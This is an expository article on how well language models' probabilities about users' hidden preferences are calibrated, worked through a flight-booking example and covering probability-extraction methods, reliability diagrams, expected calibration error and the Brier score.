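# How well language models' probabilities about their users are calibrated, and what errors cost in decisions

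## Hidden user attributes and what it means for a probability to be calibrated

An AI assistant acting for a user has her request and perhaps some history, but it usually lacks information about her income or her reasons for asking, and it cannot observe what she would choose. Most such assistants run on language models, which can assign a probability to each possibility, and the assistant can act on those probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the possibilities turn out to be true. For example, 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 70% turn out to be true.

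Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to a meeting in another city. The assistant finds a cheap nonrefundable fare and a more expensive refundable one. The user has not said which she would want, and the assistant must decide whether to book the cheap one. Software that faces this choice already exists. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. United thinks such agents pose security risks and may violate federal rules, according to *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (Campbell, 2026).

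### Hidden attributes and latent preferences

A hidden attribute is a fact about a user that the model hasn't been told and must infer, such as her age, her income, what she intends or whether she would want a non-refundable fare. A latent preference is a hidden attribute that describes how much a user values the features of the options on offer.

Researchers often write a latent preference as a list of weights. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, describe each flight *o* by four numbers (departure time, duration, number of stops and price) and each user by four weights *θ*, each of which is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The value of a flight to a user, its utility, is the sum of the features times the weights:

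U(o, θ) = o₁θ₁ + o₂θ₂ + o₃θ₃ + o₄θ₄

A user with a weight of −1 on price and 0 on everything else cares only about a low fare. A user with −0.5 on price and −1 on stops will pay extra to avoid changing planes. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses a similar flight-booking task, where the user has weights on features such as carrier and price, and the agent infers those weights from what the user says.

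*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that people rarely recall or state everything relevant in advance. In one of its test conversations, a simulated user (a model playing a person whose preferences the experimenters had fixed) wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. The user mentioned this clearly relevant preference only when the assistant asked about dietary restrictions. GPT-4o-mini asked about them in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, did so in its fifth, after questions about regional dishes and festivals.

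### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Suppose that 60% of the users who make a request like this one would want the non-refundable fare. That figure is the prior: the probability before the assistant has looked at anything particular to this user. The assistant then sees that her calendar marks the meeting as tentative. Suppose too that the mark appears for 20% of the users who would want the fare and for 60% of those who would not. (All these figures are invented.) Bayes' rule combines them:

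P(wants fare | tentative) = P(tentative | wants fare) × P(wants fare) / P(tentative)

= (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

Counting users gives the same answer. Of 100 users, 60 would want the fare, and 12 of those 60 have a tentative meeting. Of the other 40, 24 have one. So 36 users have a tentative meeting, and 12 of them, or one third, would want the fare. This one third is the posterior, the probability after the assistant has taken the evidence into account. If more evidence arrives, the posterior becomes the next prior. In the task that Tsvilodub and colleagues study, the assistant learns over five rounds which of three flights the user preferred, and the ideal assistant updates its probabilities after each round.

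Bayes' rule guarantees only that the posterior is consistent with the prior and likelihoods used to calculate it. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that language models without specific training often fall back on crude assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. If that assumption enters the calculation as a prior of 90% and the other numbers stay the same, the posterior is 75%. The arithmetic is correct, but only a third of users with a tentative meeting want the fare. Finding the error requires comparing the probabilities with what users actually want.

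### What calibration requires

Calibration makes that comparison exact. Let Y be 1 if a user would want the fare and 0 if not, and let the stated probability be whatever number the model produces for Y = 1. The model is calibrated if, for every value r that it states,

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = r) = r

If the model is calibrated, 70% of the users for whom it stated a 70% probability of wanting the fare did want it. The same must hold for the users at 20% and for those at 95%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains on 60% of the days with a predicted 60% chance of rain. They also explain that someone who must make a decision using only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to treat the stated number as the true probability.

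The P in the definition is a frequency in some population, so a model is calibrated only with respect to a particular population. Suppose that half of the users are students, 80% of whom would want the cheap fare, and half are business travellers, 40% of whom would. A model that assigns every user a 60% probability of wanting it is calibrated over the whole population. At a company's travel desk where every user is a business traveller, the same model's probabilities would all be 20 points too high.

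Medicine has well-documented cases of this. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The formula had stayed the same while patients and surgery changed. For language models the population is even less definite, because no single table of training data defines it. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked models about individual people and named the population in the prompt (US residents surveyed in 2018), because one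 set of probabilities cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once.

### What calibration leaves open about one person

The user with the flight belongs to many groups. She may be a business traveller and a parent, and her meeting is tentative. The share of people who would want the fare differs from group to group, and the definition of calibration doesn't specify which share applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Lily Hu (2024) raises it against the common claim that a risk score used in courts or hospitals, if calibrated within each of several groups, "means the same thing" for every individual in them. She argues that a forecaster who is sometimes wrong is not calibrated within the group of people they were wrong about. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, so anyone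 who reads a calibrated score as one person's own probability has assumed, without argument, that the groups that were checked are the right ones.

Nobody can pick out Hu's troublesome group in advance, because membership depends on the answers. This suggests a weaker requirement, which computer scientists call multicalibration, that the probabilities be calibrated within each of many groups fixed beforehand. Gopalan and Hu explain that this protects small groups whose errors vanish in the overall average, such as patients with an unusual medical history. Multicalibration makes the choice of reference class more careful, but someone still has to choose the groups, and the available data and computing power limit how many they can include.

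Two calibrated forecasters can therefore disagree about the same case. Gopalan and Hu note that one may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Such disagreements can matter, as in a comparison of two heart disease risk scores, Framingham and QRISK2, cited in *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*. The scores varied considerably in their predictions of high risk, although their calibration and discrimination across the population were comparable.

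### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is also easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows only that 60% of users want the non-refundable fare can be perfectly calibrated by stating 60% for every user. But these forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to rank users who want the fare above those who do not. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen user who wants the fare has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen user who does not, with ties counting half. Every comparison is a tie when all users have the same stated probability, so this forecaster's AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

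A forecaster who uses the calendar states a probability of one third for the 36 users in 100 who have a tentative meeting, as Bayes' rule requires. Of the other 64 users, 48 want the fare, so the forecaster states 75% for them. These forecasts are also calibrated, and their AUC is 0.70. If the forecaster exaggerated them to 5% and 95% respectively, the AUC would still be 0.70 because the order of the users would not change, but the forecasts would no longer be calibrated. They would be overconfident, which means that the probabilities are nearer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies warrant.

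| Forecaster | Tentative meeting (12 of 36 want the fare) | Other users (48 of 64 want it) | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 60% | yes | 0.50 |
| Calendar | 33% | 75% | yes | 0.70 |
| Exaggerated calendar | 5% | 95% | no | 0.70 |

EuroSCORE resembled the last row in that its AUC showed no systematic decline, staying between 0.79 and 0.85, while its predicted risks drifted far above the real ones. Van Calster and colleagues say that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model moves to a new place or time. A good AUC for a language model's guesses about its users is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can rely on the stated probabilities.

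### Uncertainty that no model could remove

The calendar forecaster in the table could not have done better with the same information. Two users can send the same request and have the same mark in their calendars when only one of them wants the fare, and no forecaster, however intelligent, could tell them apart from that evidence. The best possible forecaster states, for each combination of visible features, the true share of such users who want the fare. For questions about people, that share is often something like 60%.

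Gopalan and Hu give the standard decomposition that makes this precise. Write p for the stated probability and p* for the best possible forecaster's. The mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, known as the Brier score, then splits into two parts:

E[(Y − p)²] = E[(p − p*)²] + E[(Y − p*)²]

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second does not depend on p, and in the example it is 0.20 when the calendar is the only information available, which is also the calendar forecaster's total score. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.24 and the exaggerated forecasts score about 0.25, so in this case overconfidence does slightly more harm than ignoring the calendar.

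Nobody observes p* outside an invented example, so a poor score could come from a poor model or from users who are hard to predict. Gopalan and Hu add that the outcomes may be truly random or may follow from causes too complex for the forecaster's methods. The score is the same in both cases. The user may know which fare she wants even though the assistant's evidence leaves it uncertain, and the assistant can reduce that uncertainty by seeing her past bookings or asking her.

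Researchers mostly test language models on questions like what the capital of Australia is, where the answer can be looked up and is the same every time the question is asked. A model can look calibrated on such questions just by being accurate. If it answers 95% of them correctly and states 95% every time, its probabilities match the frequencies, even though it hasn't shown that it can tell certain cases from uncertain ones. In the flight example, someone who sees only the calendar and always guesses the likelier answer will be right for 72 of the 100 users (48 of the 64, and 24 of the 36). No rule based on the calendar can do better, so a model that still states 95% is off by at least 23 points on average, however capable it is. Cruz and colleagues point out that ordinary question-answering tests require an accurate model to be highly confident, whereas the best predictor of facts about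 people would often give low-confidence answers. They tested models on census records for this reason.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between confidence in a single answer, which should be judged by whether the answer is correct, and a spread of outputs over many valid answers, which should be judged against a reference distribution. A hidden attribute shares features of both cases, because there is one right answer for this user but the evidence supports only a distribution over users like her. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also argue that language models overestimate the probability that they have understood what a user intends, and cite earlier work in which models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification.

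### From evidence to action

The expected utility of an action is its value averaged over the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average.

For the flight, the assistant uses the evidence (the request and the calendar) to estimate the probability that the user would want the non-refundable fare. It then uses that probability to calculate the expected utility of booking the fare, which it compares with the alternatives. Tsvilodub and colleagues test these steps separately, and they point out that different probabilities can lead to the same choice because the later steps are many-to-one. An assistant that puts the probability at 75% and one that puts it at 95% may well buy the same ticket, and nobody could tell from the purchase which estimate was better.

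## How a probability is obtained from a language model

The flight assistant needs the probability that the user would want the non-refundable fare. Researchers have four main ways to get a probability from a language model. They can read off the probabilities that the model gives to lettered answers, ask it to write a percentage, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask how likely the evidence would be under each possibility and apply Bayes' rule themselves. These methods can produce four different numbers from the same model. In the invented example, the right answer for a user with a tentative meeting is one third.

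### Token probabilities of lettered answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To use these probabilities, a researcher describes the request and the calendar, asks whether the user would want the non-refundable fare, lists "A. Yes" and "B. No", and ends the prompt with "Answer:". Suppose the model then gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36. The other 0.10 goes to tokens such as "The", which would begin some other kind of reply. Dividing by the total for the two letters removes this remainder:

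P(yes) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

Rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 100% gives a figure that means little if the model gave much of its probability to other tokens. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested models on questions with known odds, such as the colour of a marble drawn from a bag. In eight base models, the colours in the bag received only 30% to 54% of the probability on average, compared with 54% to 100% in the post-trained versions. The total also depends on which tokens count as an answer. Lovering and colleagues add up "red", "Red" and the versions with a leading space, whereas Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, keep only the most probable variant of each option.

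The order of the options is a bigger problem. Suppose the researcher swaps them, so that A now means no, and the model gives A 0.63 and B 0.27. The probability of yes has fallen from 60% to 30%, although nothing about the user has changed. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging over the orders, which gives 45% here.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, the model chose A under all four answer orders tested. When the correct answer, "heat", was at B, C and D, it received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the wrong answer at A received the rest. Averaging over the orders still gives the correct answer, because a different wrong answer was at A each time, while "heat" always received a substantial share.

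Researchers disagree about whether the letter or the position causes the bias. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter matters more, while *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more on legal questions. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, separated the two effects by testing both answer orders and both assignments of the letters. They had gpt-6-luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, play students with hidden preferences who chose between two tutors' answers. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the model leaned by 0.24 to 0.48 towards the answer shown first and by 0.13 to 0.23 towards the letter A.

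A lean of 0.38 on that scale would move a probability of 50% to 59%, but one of 95% only to 96.5%. Order bias is therefore hard to see on questions that a model finds easy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed frontier models' answers on only 0.5% to 6.2% of items, with no systematic preference for a position. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Questions about what a user wants are often uncertain enough to fall in that range, so finding little order bias on exams is weak evidence that a model's answers to these questions are free of it.

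In the tutoring experiment, averaging the two orders removed the constant bias toward one position, but not the order effects that varied between pairs of answers. The log-odds from the two orders correlated at only 0.65 to 0.72.

### Verbalised probabilities

The second procedure is to ask the model for the probability. The prompt contains the same description of the user and an instruction to state the probability that she would want the fare, as a number from 0 to 100. The model writes a number, such as "70", and a program reads it. This works with any model that follows instructions.

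When models write their probabilities as numbers, they tend to use only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in their own answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. If an assistant books the fare only when the probability exceeds 92%, its decision can depend on whether the model happens to write 90 or 95.

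The rating scale also affects the result. All the models separated their right answers from their wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 60 to 100, the replies still clustered near the top. Converting those replies to a scale from 0 to 100 lowers them, so a reply of 95 becomes 87.5%.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, show the same clustering. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three small open reasoning models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. These experiments measured confidence in an answer that the model had just chosen. The most common values may differ when a model is asked for the probability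 that a user wants a particular fare, because low numbers are as natural as high ones there.

The probability a model gives can change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers to trivia questions and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised the probability by 11 points on average. "Would want the non-refundable fare" and "would accept a ticket she cannot cancel" might also get different probabilities for the same user.

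### Frequencies over repeated samples

A researcher can also ask the model the lettered question many times and count how often it answers yes. This requires some randomness in the replies, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so every reply is in principle the same. At temperature 1, it draws tokens according to their probabilities. If it answers with a letter immediately, the share of yes answers then approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. If it reasons first, the share also averages over the different lines of reasoning.

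Small numbers of samples distort the result. Puech and colleagues drew four choices per prompt from gpt-6-luna. They preferred sampling to token probabilities because post-training need not preserve the calibration of the latter. Four identical choices would give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so they added half a count to each side. If n of the four answers are yes, the estimate is

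P(yes) = (n + 0.5) / (4 + 1)

The estimate can only be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A model that answers yes all four times gets 4.5/5 = 0.9, whether it would answer yes 90% or 99.9% of the time in a long series. A model that answers yes 75% of the time will also get 0.9 in about 32% of sets of four answers. If the underlying rate is q, the estimate averages 0.1 + 0.8q, which pulls strong preferences towards 0.5.

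All four choices agreed on 73% to 79% of the prompts. Each pair of tutors' answers had 16 choices, four for each combination of order and letters, and on 38% to 41% of the pairs all 16 favored the same answer. Those pairs still received a probability of 90%, because Puech and colleagues averaged four log-odds that were each at their ceiling. Pooling the 16 choices before smoothing would have allowed 16.5/17, or 97%. With a single prompt, reaching 99% takes 49 samples that all agree.

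In this experiment the ceiling may have helped. Two of the researchers judged which answer the described students would prefer, and when the model's estimate was 0.9, they chose the answer the model rated most likely 85% of the time. The unanimous samples had overstated how clear the choice was, and the smoothing happened to correct much of this. If nearly everyone with the same profile shared a preference, the smoothing would make the estimate too low.

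### A posterior assembled outside the model

In the fourth procedure, the researcher lists the hypotheses (the user wants the fare, or she does not) and asks the model how likely the tentative calendar entry would be under each. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with a prior to give the probability that she wants the fare, so the model never answers that question itself. If the prior is 60% and the model returns the true likelihoods of 20% and 60%, the result is 33%. If it returns 30% and 50%, the result is 47%.

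Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, applied this to 900 questions about pairs of people in a simulated household. In one scene, Jessica directs Kevin to a cabinet that does not contain the magazine he wants, and the question is whether she is helping or hindering him. Their system first used Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe what happened in the video. GPT-4o then turned each answer option into a hypothesis H about the person's goal and beliefs, and its token probabilities supplied the likelihood of each action a and each utterance u:

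P(H | evidence) ∝ P(H) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | past, H) × ∏ₜ P(uₜ | past, H)

The symbol ∏ₜ means that the terms for all time steps are multiplied together, and ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to sum to 1 over the hypotheses. The system chose the right option in 76.6% of cases, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o when asked directly and 93.5% for people. GPT-4o reached only 53.2% even when it was given the correct actions, so better reading of the video does not explain the gain. Shi and colleagues suggest that language models are better at generating what a person with a given aim would do than at inferring the aim from what the person did. The experiment counted correct choices, so it does not show whether the posteriors were calibrated, and GPT-4o is a model from 2024.

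The formula includes the word "past" to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the user also writes that the meeting might move. If the model scores this message separately, with the same probabilities of 20% and 60%, the posterior falls from one third to one seventh. But the message may only repeat what the calendar already showed, in which case the posterior should stay at one third. Scoring each observation given the earlier ones avoids this error, but requires more computation as the history grows.

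Someone also has to supply the prior and the list of hypotheses. The posterior always sums to 100% over that list, even if the true explanation is missing from it, as it might be if the user's employer forbids non-refundable fares. Errors in the description of the evidence also carry over into the posterior. For example, the video model in *MuMA-ToM* sometimes reported that a person had taken something from the fridge when she had only opened and closed it. Systems that choose which question to ask a user next often rely on the same calculation.

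### Why the numbers disagree

The procedures measure different things. A token probability describes how a text is likely to continue, and the most likely continuation of a question is often its best answer. In one of the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues, the correct probability of red was 50.2%, and GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. That is a poor forecast, but "red" is the best single guess, so a model trained to give best guesses can be expected to choose it nearly every time. For the flight user, such a model could give "yes" a token probability close to zero, answer "no" in every sample and still write "33%" when asked for a number.

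Studies of older models found only a loose relation between these measures. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's token probabilities with its choice among six phrases from "very certain" to "very uncertain" and found an average rank correlation of 0.42 over five sets of questions. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 on individual questions for GPT-3.5 and three other models. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than verbalized confidence did, but only after the researchers fitted a separate threshold for each set of questions.

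Kim and Kang show that comparisons between token probabilities and verbalised ones can depend on the context in which the token probability is calculated. They kept each model's free-text answer fixed and calculated its probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token probability's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The verbalised probability's AUC stayed at 0.70, so it was better in the first context and worse in the second. When the models chose among lettered options instead, the AUC shifted by only 0.04 on average and the context never changed which measure did better, which is a good reason to use lettered options for questions about users.

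Some uses also need finer distinctions than a verbalised number can offer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested how well models detect unsafe requests and fabricated claims when only 1% of acceptable cases may be wrongly flagged. With verbalised scores, the models caught 15.5% of the bad cases when they reasoned first and 10% when they did not. Token probabilities caught more. Rounding is a plausible cause, since no threshold can separate cases that received the same number.

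### What current interfaces permit

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all four procedures, but the strongest commercial models allow much less. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, returns no token probabilities (logprobs), accepts no custom temperature and cannot run with reasoning turned off. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* had already received the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from several GPT-5 models, although GPT-5.1 returned some logprobs. On Google's developer forum, an undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in the thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* says that logprobs are not available for Gemini models accessed through the OpenAI-compatible interface.

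Anthropic's models restrict sampling in a similar way. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many models, lists temperature as unsupported on Claude Opus 5 in *Day 0 Support*, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it as ignored on Sonnet 5. LiteLLM also lists prefill as unsupported on Opus 5. Prefill lets developers write the first words of the model's reply, so without it developers can't force the reply to begin with a letter.

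A researcher can still ask such models for a number or count repeated answers, but only with the randomness the provider has set. The researcher can also assemble a posterior if the model writes the likelihoods as numbers, but this makes the rounding problem worse, because rounding a likelihood of 1% to zero permanently eliminates a hypothesis. A few commercial products return probabilities. Puech and colleagues used one called TypeSafe Jev, which gives a probability for each option to two decimal places. In one of their calculations, they replaced anything below 0.001 with that value so that a zero would not eliminate a hypothesis. OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October 2026, returns answers in a fixed format from gpt-6-luna, but the changelog does not mention probabilities.

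### What makes a model probability reproducible

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for anyone who compares token and verbalised probabilities. It asks for the full prompt, the settings that produced the answer, the exact text that preceded the scored answer and the way the researcher combined the probabilities of its tokens. The experiments with order, scales, samples and likelihoods add further items:

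| Procedure | Details that change the number |
|---|---|
| Any | Exact model version and date of the run; full prompt, including hidden system instructions; reasoning setting |
| Token probabilities | Letters and order of the options; averaging method; token variants included; share of probability outside the options |
| Verbalised probability | Exact wording of the possibility; scale and meaning of its ends; whether the model answers before it gives the number; treatment of unreadable replies |
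| Repeated samples | Number of samples per prompt; temperature; smoothing formula; whether counts or log-odds are averaged |
| Assembled posterior | Hypotheses and prior; wording of each observation; source of the likelihoods; earlier evidence included in each one |

OpenAI replaced the model it offers as "chat-latest" three times between August and November 2026, so a paper that gives only this name does not identify the model whose probabilities it reports.

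## Reliability diagrams and calibration error: how they are computed and what they miss

A single outcome cannot show whether a stated probability was right. If a model gives a user a 70% chance of wanting the non-refundable fare and she turns it down, 70% may still be right for users like her. Researchers therefore collect many cases, each with a stated probability and an outcome of 1 or 0, then group them and compare the probabilities with the outcomes in each group.

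### Building a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace it back to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920, and mention that OpenAI used one in its technical report on GPT-4. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width.
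2. Put each case into the bin that contains its stated probability.
3. For each bin, calculate the average stated probability and the share of cases whose outcome was 1.
4. Plot the share against the average, and draw the diagonal, where the two are equal.
5. Underneath, draw a histogram of the number of cases in each bin.

The exaggerated calendar forecaster from the flight example stated 5% for 36 users, of whom 12 wanted the fare, and 95% for 64 users, of whom 48 did. Only two bins contain cases, so the diagram has two points, one at a stated 5% and an observed 33%, the other at a stated 95% and an observed 75%. The left point lies above the diagonal and the right one below it, so a line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the typical sign of overconfidence. An underconfident forecaster produces a line steeper than the diagonal. If all the points lie below the diagonal,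 the forecaster has overstated the probability throughout.

### Expected calibration error and confidence bias

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|

For the exaggerated forecaster, this gives 0.36 × |0.05 − 0.333| + 0.64 × |0.95 − 0.75| = 0.102 + 0.128 = 0.23.

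The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so Cruz and colleagues add a signed measure, the confidence bias. Within each bin, they average the model's probability for the answer it considers more likely and subtract the share of those answers that were correct. They then add up the weighted differences without taking absolute values. The exaggerated forecaster is always 95% confident in the answer it considers more likely and is right for 72 users in 100, so its confidence bias is +0.23. A negative value would mean underconfidence. Because the differences keep their signs, the total equals average confidence minus accuracy for any choice of bins.

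*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark covering GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, reports a similar signed average, the mean of the stated probability minus the outcome. For hidden attributes, the result depends on which probability is used. If it is the probability that a user wants the fare, the exaggerated forecaster's average is 62.6%, and 60% of users want it. The signed average is only 0.026 because the forecaster's probabilities are too high for some users and too low for others, and these errors mostly cancel.

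Conversely, a model can consistently overstate the probability of "yes" and still have zero confidence bias. Suppose it states 80% for half of the users and 20% for the rest, while the true shares are 70% and 10%. The signed average shows the 10-point overstatement. But the model's confidence in the likelier answer is always 80%, and that answer is right for 70% of one half and 90% of the other, or 80% overall, so the confidence bias is zero. An ECE calculated from the same confidence values is also zero. A study that reports only confidence in the likelier answer can therefore fail to show a consistent lean towards "yes".

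### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score averages squared errors over single cases, so it needs no bins. It mixes several qualities, however, which a standard decomposition separates. For forecasts that take a limited number of values, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give it as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

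Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated value and the frequency observed for it, so a low figure is good. Resolution is the average squared distance between those observed frequencies and the overall frequency. It is high when the forecaster has separated users who are likely to want the fare from users who are not. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself, and no forecaster can change it. The three forecasters from the flight example compare as follows:

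| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calendar | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Exaggerated calendar | 0.23 | 0.055 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.255 |

The exaggerated forecaster has the worst Brier score but the same resolution as the calendar forecaster, so it separates the cases equally well and only its probabilities need correcting. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same pattern in real weather forecasts. On 86 days in Niamey, Niger, the forecasts of a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Yet the model distinguished wet days from dry ones better than two of the three forecasts it was compared with.

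ECE and the Brier score can rank methods in opposite orders. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence on 842 questions, of which 28% were answered correctly. A signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had a higher ECE than recalibrated verbalised confidence, but twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147). The verbalised confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate, never exceeding 50% in nine of the ten test conditions. An assistant that has to distinguish between users would therefore do better with the consensus signal, despite its higher ECE.

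Brier scores also depend on how uncertain the outcomes are, so they are hard to compare across attributes or populations. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of exam questions in many languages, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 42%, but its Brier score there, 0.196, was nearly its best outside English. A model can get figures like these by giving a probability of about 42% to answers that are almost always wrong. Its Brier score would be about 0.18, the square of 0.42, whereas a perfectly calibrated forecaster of coin tosses gets a worse score of 0.25.

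### Errors that cancel inside a bin

A forecaster might give 50 users a 90% probability of wanting the fare, when 35 of them (70%) want it, and another 50 users a 60% probability, when 40 of them (80%) want it. If each group has its own bin, both gaps are 0.20, so the ECE is 0.20. If there are only two bins, split at 50%, all 100 users fall into the upper bin. Their average stated probability is 75%, and 75 of them want the fare, so the ECE is 0.

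Ten bins separate these two groups, but the same problem can still occur on a smaller scale within a bin. If a model gives a probability of 91% for users of whom 99% want the fare, and 99% for equally many users of whom 91% want it, the top bin shows no gap, although the average error is 8 points.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any fixed set of bins and any model with continuous outputs, they show that there is a contrived population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also found a milder version of the effect in an image classifier that they had already recalibrated. They measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but found with finer bins that it was at least twice that.

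### Noise that looks like error

Finer bins contain fewer cases, which creates an error in the other direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster states 70% for 20 users. On average 14 of them want the fare, but the number will often be 12 or 16 by chance, so the average gap between the observed share and 70% is about 0.08.

Chance gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies do not cancel across bins, because expected calibration error (ECE) takes absolute values. With 200 users spread evenly over ten bins, and each stated probability in the middle of its bin, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.07. That is too few users to distinguish this forecaster from one with a modest real error. With 100 times as many users, the average would fall to about 0.007.

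Kumar, Liang and Ma analyse a correction from meteorology. It works with squared gaps and subtracts from each the amount that chance would be expected to contribute:

corrected squared gap = (s − ŷ)² − ŷ(1 − ŷ) / (m − 1)

Here s is the stated probability, ŷ the observed frequency and m the number of cases with that stated probability. If 16 of the 20 users want the fare, the squared gap is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The correction is 0.8 × 0.2 / 19 = 0.0084, which leaves 0.0016. A single corrected gap can be negative, but a calibrated forecaster's corrected gaps average zero over many samples.

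With the correction, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in direct proportion to it. Going from one bin to 100 therefore multiplies the requirement by 10 instead of 100. This guarantee applies to squared errors when each bin contains a reasonable share of the cases. For ECE itself, Kumar, Liang and Ma offer a similar correction that worked in their experiments but is unproven. Neither correction recovers errors that cancel out within a bin.

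### Choosing bins for clustered numbers

Equal-width bins are easy to read, but some may hold thousands of cases and others only a few. Equal-count (quantile) bins each hold the same number of cases, which spreads the noise more evenly. But these bins are wide where stated probabilities are rare, so errors there can cancel unnoticed. Cruz and colleagues report ECE with both kinds.

Verbalised probabilities cause trouble for both equal-count and equal-width bins, because models write so few different numbers. Splitting identical numbers across equal-count bins requires an arbitrary way of breaking ties. With equal-width bins, the result can depend on whether a reply of exactly 90% goes in the bin below 90% or the one above. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) calculated ECE for GPT-5.2 on exam questions with different numbers of bins, and the results for 10 and 20 bins differed by about 13% in relative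 terms.

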